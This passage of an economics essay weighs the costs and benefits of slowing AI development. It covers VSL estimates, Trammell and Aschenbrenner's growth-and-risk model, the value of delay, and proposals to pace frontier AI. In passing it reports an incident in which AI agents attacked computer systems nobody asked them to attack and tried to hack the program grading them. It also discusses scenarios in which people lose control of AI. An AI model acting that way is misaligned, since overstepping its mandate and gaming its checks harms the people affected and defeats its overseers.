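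The threat of one disaster can also change the value of preventing another. A recession makes survivors poorer, which raises the value of preventing a pandemic. In the pandemic paper, the threat of recessions accounts for about 40 percent of what people would pay to avoid pandemics. In contrast, the risk that an engineered virus might kill everyone lowers the value of preventing extinction by AI, because prevention would save fewer years of life. With a 3 percent chance of extinction from another cause, the benefit is about 3 percent smaller. Jones leaves such risks out of the calculation because they are small by comparison.

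### Objections to using the VSL

Martin and Pindyck put the total value of American lives at about $3,000 trillion, which is more than Americans could pay. The country's GDP over the next 40 years is roughly $800 trillion. They conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay when very many lives are at stake. They also cite an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues that people with a VSL of $8.4 million would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death.

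Neither figure weakens the case for modest spending much. Reducing a small risk doesn't require paying the full value of every American life at once, and for a risk of 1 percent the correction for limited budgets is small. Martin and Pindyck test a VSL of 2 or 3 times lifetime consumption instead of 7, and still find that people should give up 4 to 9 percent of their consumption to avoid pandemics. For AI, a VSL of $3 million would mean that an extra $1 billion has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1 million to be worthwhile, instead of 1 in 3 million. That is a difference of about a factor of three, and experts disagree about the risk itself by a much larger factor.

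Estimates of the VSL also come mostly from risks that workers choose and are paid to take. People do not choose to face extinction by AI, and most are not paid for it. The manner of death may matter too. Officials in the United States and Britain have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because it is a more unpleasant way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. The argument is weaker for a sudden extinction that nobody sees coming.

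A more serious objection is that using a fairly well-measured VSL makes guesses about everything else look more precise than they are. The EPA gave a similar reason in 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on cleaner air, although it had decades of medical evidence on how pollution kills. There are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate the risk, and no study has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers it. Jones's simulations do not solve this problem, because the ranges they draw from are also guesses. For example, half of the runs in the main set assume a risk of more than 1 percent.

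The best reply is to work out how much a programme would have to lower the risk to justify its cost, as the test for an extra $1 billion does. Officials then need only judge whether the programme would lower the risk by at least 1 in 3 million, which is easier than estimating the risk and the effect exactly. Two reasonable people could still differ on this by a factor of 100, but a government that refuses to make the judgement has in effect decided that the programme is worth nothing.

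Some longtermists would reject the VSL for the opposite reason, that it counts only what living people would pay. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a method that gives them 20 percent of the benefit leaves out nearly everything that matters. Shulman and Thornley answer that a democratic government has to act on its citizens' preferences, and that longtermists should try to change those preferences by argument. Their answer is about what governments may do, and it doesn't settle how bad extinction would be. Someone who thinks extinction far worse than 8 billion separate deaths can accept every number in the calculation and still regard the result as a minimum.

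## Whether slower technology lowers the total risk

Jones's risk cutoffs assume that a society is safe if it refuses a dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute this. If risky technology already exists, a society that stops advancing remains exposed to it. Further progress may bring technical remedies, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total existential risk is usually above zero and may well be high. A society growing more slowly than that could increase both consumption and safety by speeding up.

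The argument began in a draft with the same title, which Aschenbrenner circulated in 2019 while at Columbia University. Critics usually cite the 2020 version. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In that case, even a short stagnation could do lasting harm. But he acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

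In an earlier version of their joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced that model with a simpler one and distinguished two kinds of danger. State risk builds up for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. Transition risk comes from advancing to new technology, like the risk that an experiment goes wrong.

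### Crossing dangerous ground faster

Suppose all danger is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The area under a graph of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative risk, X, and humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−X). A cumulative risk of 0.1 means about a 90 percent chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 1 means about 37 percent. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if X remains finite over all time, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough.

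As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once. The faster it moves, the less time society spends there, so each level adds to cumulative risk in proportion to

hazard rate at that level / speed of advance.

Moving through a stretch of technological development twice as fast halves the risk incurred on that stretch. The risk at later levels of technology stays the same, because society still reaches them, only sooner.

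Acceleration can still look dangerous while it happens. If new technology is currently raising the yearly risk, faster progress raises it sooner. The total risk falls because society also spends less time at dangerous levels.

If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. But a permanent acceleration might make survival possible. For example, suppose doubling the level of technology halves the hazard rate. If technology grows by the same amount each year, the hazard rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain, but if it grows with the square of time, humanity has a chance of surviving forever.

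Stagnation removes that chance. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would go through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. With enough resets, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

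A boom followed by a bust differs from an acceleration because technology jumps ahead for a few years and then returns to its old path. Society therefore spends extra time at a more dangerous level of technology without reaching the safer levels any earlier.

### Why a richer society might become safer

None of this shows that the hazard rate will eventually fall, and technology has arguably raised it so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting a fall is the rising value of life. In their model, a social planner can let people consume everything that technology makes possible or give up part of it for safety. Giving up consumption includes banning dangerous products as well as paying for services such as pandemic detection. In their main example, the yearly hazard rate is

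0.00012 × A × x²,

where A is the highest consumption that technology allows and x is the share of it that people actually consume. If x stays the same, doubling A doubles the hazard. If society instead keeps its consumption constant and puts all its new capacity into safety, x halves and so does the hazard. If safety spending could not outpace technology in this way, humanity could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

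At first people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more than extra safety, so the planner gives up no consumption and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to reduce x and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

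Whether the hazard falls far enough for lasting survival depends on γ. The planner keeps cutting consumption, c, until the utility lost from a further 1 percent cut equals the value of the added safety. The utility loss is proportional to c^(1−γ), and the value of the added safety is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of humanity's future. When γ is above 1, the value of the future is bounded, so the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to c^(1−γ). With γ = 2, it halves each time consumption doubles. When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as c^(1−γ), so the hazard rate settles at a constant level.

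The table uses their formulas with technology growing by 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent. The elasticities are again calculated assuming that a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption.

| γ | Income elasticity of the VSL today | Yearly hazard rate in the long run | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.6 | settles at 0.57% | impossible |
| 0.83 | 1 | settles at 0.17% | impossible |
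| 1 | 1.17 | falls towards zero, but too slowly | impossible |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | falls by 0.4% a year | possible |
| 2 | 2.17 | falls by 0.67% a year | possible |

With the elasticities that most studies find for rich countries, catastrophe is therefore certain in this model, and growth may bring it closer. At a hazard of 0.57 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 175 years, compared with 1,000 years at a constant 0.1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten humanity's expected lifetime when γ is below 1. They focus on values above 1, partly because those produce the important results and partly to match published estimates. Like Jones, they include Chetty's estimates among the published ones they match, although Chetty's averages are below 1.

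Even when γ is above 1, lasting survival is possible only if technology grows fast enough. With γ = 1.5, growth by a steady percentage each year is fast enough, but growth by a fixed amount is not.

### A ten-year leap

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5 and a year of life today is worth 4 times a year's consumption, which together imply an income elasticity of 1.75. The example starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. The hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year, which they chose to match a figure Stern used in 2007. It peaks at nearly 0.18 percent around year 100 and then declines. From the present onwards, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of lasting survival.

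If technology leapt ahead by ten years today, society would skip ten years of risk at today's hazard rates. Cumulative risk would fall by about 0.011 and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain because the risk in any one decade is small. If technology grew twice as fast forever, cumulative risk would at least halve and the chance of survival would rise to at least 81 percent. The prospect of faster growth can also improve safety before the growth arrives, because a better future is worth more effort to protect.

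The benefits of the leap come late. Most of the danger comes after the hazard rate peaks, because the rate then takes roughly 150 years to halve. The same parameters imply that a ten-year leap would raise the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years from about 3.4 to 4.0 percent. It would take about a century for the leap to make humanity more likely to have survived. For more than two centuries, freezing technology at today's level would be safer than growth, even though it makes eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not report these shorter-run results.

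A reader noticed the same problem in Aschenbrenner's first draft during a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the first 100 years, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. They aim their case for speed at people who care about humanity's survival over the very long run, many of whom have favoured slowing down. Someone who cares only about surviving the next 50 years would, on safety grounds, prefer the slower path in their example.

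Another reader, in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that the case for speeding through the danger fails if the peak is high enough. When all danger is state risk, a high peak is no reason to go slowly, because a slower society still has to cross it and spends longer doing so. It is a better reason to stop. Crossing a peak with a cumulative risk of 2 has an 86 percent chance of killing everyone, and a society that stopped where the risk is 0.1 percent a year would take 2,000 years to incur as much risk.

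### When new discoveries are the danger

With transition risk, speed no longer has an automatic advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to cover the same ground, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If safety policy does not respond, the result depends on ζ:

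- With ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed lowers the total risk by 29 percent.
- With ζ = 1, it leaves the total unchanged.
- With ζ = 2, it doubles the total.

When ζ is 1, each discovery carries a fixed risk, however soon the next one follows. Jones makes this assumption in his Russian roulette model and in his work on AI. If all danger is transition risk, permanent stagnation is the safest path because it avoids the risk from every further discovery.

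A ζ above 1 means experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another. This could happen if researchers learn from each experiment how to make the next one safer.

A good policy response makes speed less harmful, because the planner gives up more consumption for safety when faster progress makes the present more dangerous. Suppose that γ is 2, the hazard still depends on x², and the planner has already begun to sacrifice consumption. A brief acceleration then lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 3.

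Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works roughly this way, since one network can cover any number of laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

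### The safest speed

If technology creates both state risk and transition risk and ζ is above 1, going faster lowers state risk and raises transition risk, so some intermediate speed minimises the total. The next table uses invented numbers to show the total risk of advancing technology by a given amount when ζ is 2 and policy does not respond. The column headings give the two risks at normal speed.

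| Speed of progress | State risk 4%, transition risk 1% | State risk 1%, transition risk 4% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 16.3% | 5% |
| Half of normal | 8.5% | 4% |
| Normal | 5% | 5% |
| Twice normal | 4% | 8.5% |

Society is safest with technology advancing at twice the normal speed if most of the danger comes from existing technology, and at half the normal speed if most of it comes from new discoveries. Below the safest speed, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers total risk, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner say there is no trade-off there. Above it, people have to choose between higher consumption and lower risk.

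2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes another claim from the December 2025 version of the paper, that the safest growth rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk. This conclusion is weak because the safest rate could still be very low. If the state risk in the table were 0.01 percent and the transition risk 4 percent, the safest speed would be a twentieth of normal, and a century's progress would take 2,000 years.

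The claim that the safest rate may be high matters more in practice, and it depends on how dangerous today's technology already is. The main example assumes an annual risk of 0.1 percent. If the true figure were 0.01 percent, a ten-year leap would reduce cumulative risk by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply to speeding up all technology along the same path and, as they point out, not to speeding up only some technologies. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well improve safety more than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

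AI could easily advance at a different pace from other technology. If powerful AI arrives ten years early but reliable ways to control it arrive on their original schedule, society spends ten extra years in danger. But an AI system able to do research could speed up nearly every field, including defences against pandemics and other threats. That would resemble the general acceleration in the model, although society would first have to survive building the system.

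In the 2019 discussion, the reader also raised Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If so, unsafe AI could arrive first even if effort on both increased equally. Slower progress would not automatically help either, since people would have to use the extra time to work on safety.

### Policy that responds too late

The Kuznets curve depends on a planner who responds well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures instead improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard rate at time t is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A stays at 1, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If A grows roughly with the square root of time, the chance of survival falls to 14 percent. If A grows in proportion to time or faster, catastrophe is certain.

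A government that never responds does even worse. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and rises in proportion to technology. With no growth, the cumulative chance of catastrophe takes about 690 years to reach one half. With 2 percent growth it takes about 135 years, and with 4 percent growth about 84.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower technology safer. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments now fall far short of the best policy. The planner in their main example makes sacrifices on a scale that no government has attempted to reduce existential risk. A century after the peak in risk, people consume less than a third of what technology would allow, though still about twice as much as at the peak. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell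 and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of the real sacrifice, because it leaves out consumption that regulation prevents and spending that also serves other purposes.

In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh gives reasons to expect a poor response: companies profit and countries gain strategic advantages from dangerous capabilities, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to rivals and future generations. Leigh reads Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work as being about how the composition and governance of growth affect safety, rather than whether growth is good or bad in general.

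The philosopher Thorstad made a different objection to the 2020 paper. Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument that the present danger is temporary, according to a *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. But Aschenbrenner's model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. If so, a society could consume less without becoming much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism, and its hazard rate does rise directly with technology.

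The new model still assumes that society can offset the danger of any technology by giving up enough consumption. This is plausible for pathogens, which people can monitor, and for dangerous products, which governments can ban, but less plausible for an AI system that has already escaped human control.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes society safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They say their paper gives no reason to oppose heavy restrictions on risky technology. They advise people who care about long-run survival to support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow technology as a whole. These could include a restriction on the most dangerous AI systems, but not a general halt to research.

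### Whether AI's danger grows with time or with progress

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, concludes that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 exposes people to danger for less time. This is correct if the danger comes from the time spent at each step. But if each step carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe however long it lasts, the total risk is just under 10 percent at either speed. If shorter steps leave less time for testing, the faster schedule is more dangerous.

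Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides use the example of building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" to illustrate transition risk. But AI probably creates state risk too, because a deployed system has more chances to do harm the longer it runs.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes both kinds of danger. In its scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything within 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. If the share of computing power used to make AI more capable is 7.7 percent instead of 50 percent, this takes 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems run for longer.

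The result reverses when safety research works. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across ten assumptions about how this research might reduce the danger. The figures rest on the judgements of one forecasting group, so their size means little. But they show that the same delay can raise or lower the risk, depending on what people achieve in the extra time.

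In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, a ten-year leap in technology raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1.1 percent of its previous level. Suppose that AI adds a separate, one-time extinction risk of 10 percent, and that its arrival ten years earlier, with less time to prepare, raises this to 11 percent. The two effects then cancel almost exactly. This rough comparison suggests that, for anyone who puts the danger from AI at several percent or more, even a modest effect of timing on AI's safety can outweigh the risk from ten more years with today's technology.

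## Waiting in order to learn or to make AI safer

Jones's cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a society can also wait until the risk is lower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

Delaying AI may give people time to learn how dangerous it is before they commit to it, and safety work may reduce the danger. But everyone goes without AI's benefits during the delay.

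### The value of one more year

Let p be the chance that launching AI kills everyone, and W the value of a person's life after a successful launch. Launching now is worth (1 − p) × W per person. If people wait a year, the risk falls, but a fraction m of them die first, and each of those people loses a 1 − p chance of enjoying W. Suppose that life after the launch is so long that the ordinary year people live through while waiting hardly counts. Then another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

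fall in risk > m × (1 − p).

With mortality of 1 percent a year and a risk of 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by 2 points in the first year, so waiting is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile after seven or eight years, when the risk is down to about 9 percent. If safety work removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers it by 0.2 points, and waiting is a mistake from the start. Bostrom's launch times are based on the same comparison, with 2.5 percent of people dying each year.

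People who wait also give up consumption, and the VSL can be used to express that loss as a risk of death. Suppose a year's delay costs each person $4,000, a tenth of a year's consumption. With a VSL of $10 million, people would pay that much to lower their risk of death by 0.04 percentage points, so the delay must reduce the risk by an extra 0.04 points to make up for the lost consumption. In a society ten times richer, a tenth of consumption is $40,000. If the income elasticity is 1, the VSL is $100 million and the extra reduction needed is still 0.04 points. If the elasticity starts at 0.6, the reduction needed rises to 0.08 points. With γ = 2, it falls to less than 0.004 points. When the value of life rises faster than consumption, a richer society should therefore be willing to wait for smaller improvements in safety.

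Jones's second model also includes discounting and all the later growth that a delay postpones. The table shows how many percentage points the risk must fall in a year to justify waiting. It assumes a current risk of 1 percent, growth of 10 percent with AI and 2 percent without it, and mortality of 1 percent without AI. The figures follow from the model's formulas, but Jones does not calculate them.

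| γ | AI raises only consumption | Same, for a society ten times richer | AI also halves mortality | Same, for a society ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | none | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.09 | none | 0.57 | 0.48 |

"None" means that waiting is better even if the risk never falls, because the society is too rich to accept a 1 percent risk for consumption alone. If AI raised only consumption and the income elasticity were exactly 1, the required fall would be 1.3 points at any income. Income matters much less once AI saves lives, because a delay then means more deaths as well as less consumption.

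### Learning while the technology waits

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has a disastrous flaw. In the main example, the chance of a flaw is 20 percent, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster makes a hidden flaw less likely. By Bayes's rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40.

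If the flaw appears, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and half of them cannot switch back. That irreversibility is what makes waiting valuable. A sector should switch once

yearly gain > chance of a flaw × yearly rate at which it would appear × chance of being unable to switch back × resulting loss.

The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others at an accelerating pace as a flaw comes to seem less likely. In the example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and a disaster costs one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

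A better technology can take longer to spread for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, and faster growth moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. According to the paper's formula, the first sectors switch sooner with the faster technology, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer. The example exaggerates the delay somewhat, because growth of 3.8 percent almost cancels a discount rate of 4 percent. Faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the sector's output.

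In this model, firms switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each sector's use of the technology according to the harm its firms ignore, or bar the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date.

The waits of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to extinction risk. People in the model are indifferent to risk, so the rising value of life does not affect the waits, and the disasters are ones a society can survive, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The model also assumes that people learn about a flaw equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology.

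### Learning from use

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the result depends on that last assumption. If people can discover harms only by using AI in the real world, a society that holds back learns nothing about them. It should then adopt AI faster, to get the benefits and find the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

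Whether societies can stop using AI after learning that it does harm depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could stop using chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots hurt learning. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Learning from use can help prevent extinction only if smaller failures come first and resemble the one that would cause it.

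Some warnings do come before serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack hurt no one, but it helped persuade Amodei that AI companies must slow down.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or mount an attack. Studying alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend) on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has an interest in believing that earlier calls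 to stop were premature, but the argument is still reasonable. It implies that a year of delay is worth more when capable systems already exist to study.

Testing before release offers some of the benefits of use at less risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release a system at once or try it in a controlled setting, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. This works only if the system behaves in the test as it would after release. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

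### Why a speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it is too eager to scale up because it captures an outsized share of any success or bears too little of any failure.

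The regulator could impose taxes, a permanent cap or some mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however eager it is to scale. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given only its own information. It forbids the firm to go faster and adjusts the limit as new evidence arrives.

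To see why this works, suppose the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. Then no policy can do better than the regulator's own preferred path. Since the regulator can't rule this case out, no policy can guarantee more than that path does. A firm that scales as fast as the limit allows follows this path. A firm that goes slower must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see more evidence before an irreversible step. Since the firm is more eager to scale than society is, anything that makes it hesitate should make society want to hesitate too, so its slower pace does society no harm on average.

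Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon halfway. But the proof does not determine what the limit should be, which depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger. A tax might also do better than the speed limit on average but worse in the worst case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to safety work by assuming that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but is less likely to do so at larger scales. An adaptive speed limit is still the best form of policy.

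### Proposals to slow frontier AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They wanted the "option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

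A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested how the United States could slow down on its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies devote minimum shares of computing power to customers (perhaps 70 percent) and to safety research (perhaps 25 percent). They publish the safety research, so that they gain little by passing off other work as safety.
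- Companies use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to help with AI research.
- Outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's existential risk, and the government caps it at, for example, 1 percent a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if assessors can assess risk well, because it slows companies only when that makes them safer. It also considers the cap the hardest option to run and the easiest for a government to abuse. A limit of 1 percent a month is very loose by ordinary standards. The US aviation regulator allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group proposes this limit because it doubts that companies could meet a much stricter one while AI is improving so fast.

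Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. Companies would admit independent evaluators, the industry in democratic countries would coordinate on limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. The November essay adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, but still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

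### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks whether a regulator could limit both the danger and the delay. In the main scenario, the regulator caps the combined chance of catastrophe from three companies at just under 5 percent a month and allows no stage of AI development to arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

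Both limits can be met only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety research, the last model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

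Under Gan's plan, a company first spends 12 months putting all its computing power into safety research and makes no other progress. Its computing power quadruples meanwhile, so it can then repeat its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

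Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. In the first two years they lose all of the value, because the company serves nobody until month 30. If safety research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of safety work at the start is enough to reach the same 8 percent risk, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the value over five years.

These results rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, offered "for the sake of example", that the risk is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a good risk cap. Gan works backwards from that improvement to find how productive safety research must be. The 8 percent figure is therefore derived from those judgements and cannot support them. It also rests on the assumption that everything researchers learn from early models protects later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as AI advances, Gan's plan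 needs safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk only loosely. Companies that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under Gan's plan, the monthly risk reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

If these judgements are anywhere near right, the gain in safety from waiting a year far outweighs the loss. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent is a gain of 35 percentage points, while the largest figure in the earlier table is 1.1. In Gan's model, that year cuts the cumulative risk (the hazard rate added up over time) by about 63 percent. If a year of safety work did the same to other people's estimates, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to about 2 percent, and that drop would also justify the wait. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would fall to about 0.14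 percent. With γ = 2, that gain of 0.24 points is worth a year's delay if AI raises only consumption, but not if AI also halves mortality.

Even a successful delay may leave more risk than a society should accept. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would refuse an 8 percent risk in return for 10 percent growth, but would accept it if AI also cut mortality by a tenth.

Short waits remove much less of the danger. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a month of it on its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. At that rate, Anthropic's 14 days would remove about 4 percent, and 60 to 90 days would remove 16 to 22 percent. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If AI goes through six more generations once it is improving itself, as Häggström supposes, the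 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks.

### When to take the extra time

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI is most dangerous and smart enough to help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, early months are worth more. The value of pausing for a month is

later danger that the month's safety work removes − danger from the current model during that month.

At the start of the scenario, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 of 18, the model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer, so a pause adds risk.

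The AI Futures Project's preference makes more sense if stronger models are better subjects for research, as Amodei also believes. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge fades. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to month nine. The timing matters less than pausing at all, since the risk is 27 percent if the pause starts then and 30 percent if it starts immediately.

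### When delay does harm

A slowdown can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, restricting AI research to older models adds most of its delay late, when the systems are most dangerous. Without any gains from safety research, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, about three times as much as minimum shares of computing power do.

Delay can also end in a rush. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a large stock of computing power unused for AI research, and that progress could become extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. But Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless, because companies resume with more computing power and spend less time at the most dangerous stages. This result assumes that the risk of each advance does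 not depend on its speed. If hurried advances are more dangerous, the pause could raise the total risk.

A long delay by one country could let a less careful rival take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Time spent improving security could even lengthen the lead by making those models harder to steal. The group is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then, since an early slowdown might use up part of the lead before the most dangerous period begins.

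## Whose value of life counts, and who decides

If American or Chinese developers speed up, everyone in the world faces the same danger. Jones's planner decides for one average person, but real people differ in income, age and health. The few people who control AI development also have their own interests.

### Rich and poor under one risk

When γ is above 1, a given percentage rise in consumption adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. The table applies the formula from Jones's second model to individuals, assuming that AI raises everyone's consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and leaves mortality unchanged.

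| Yearly consumption | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 42% | 21% |
| $20,000 | 39% | 10% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 36% | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 2.4% |
| $160,000 | 32% | 1.2% |

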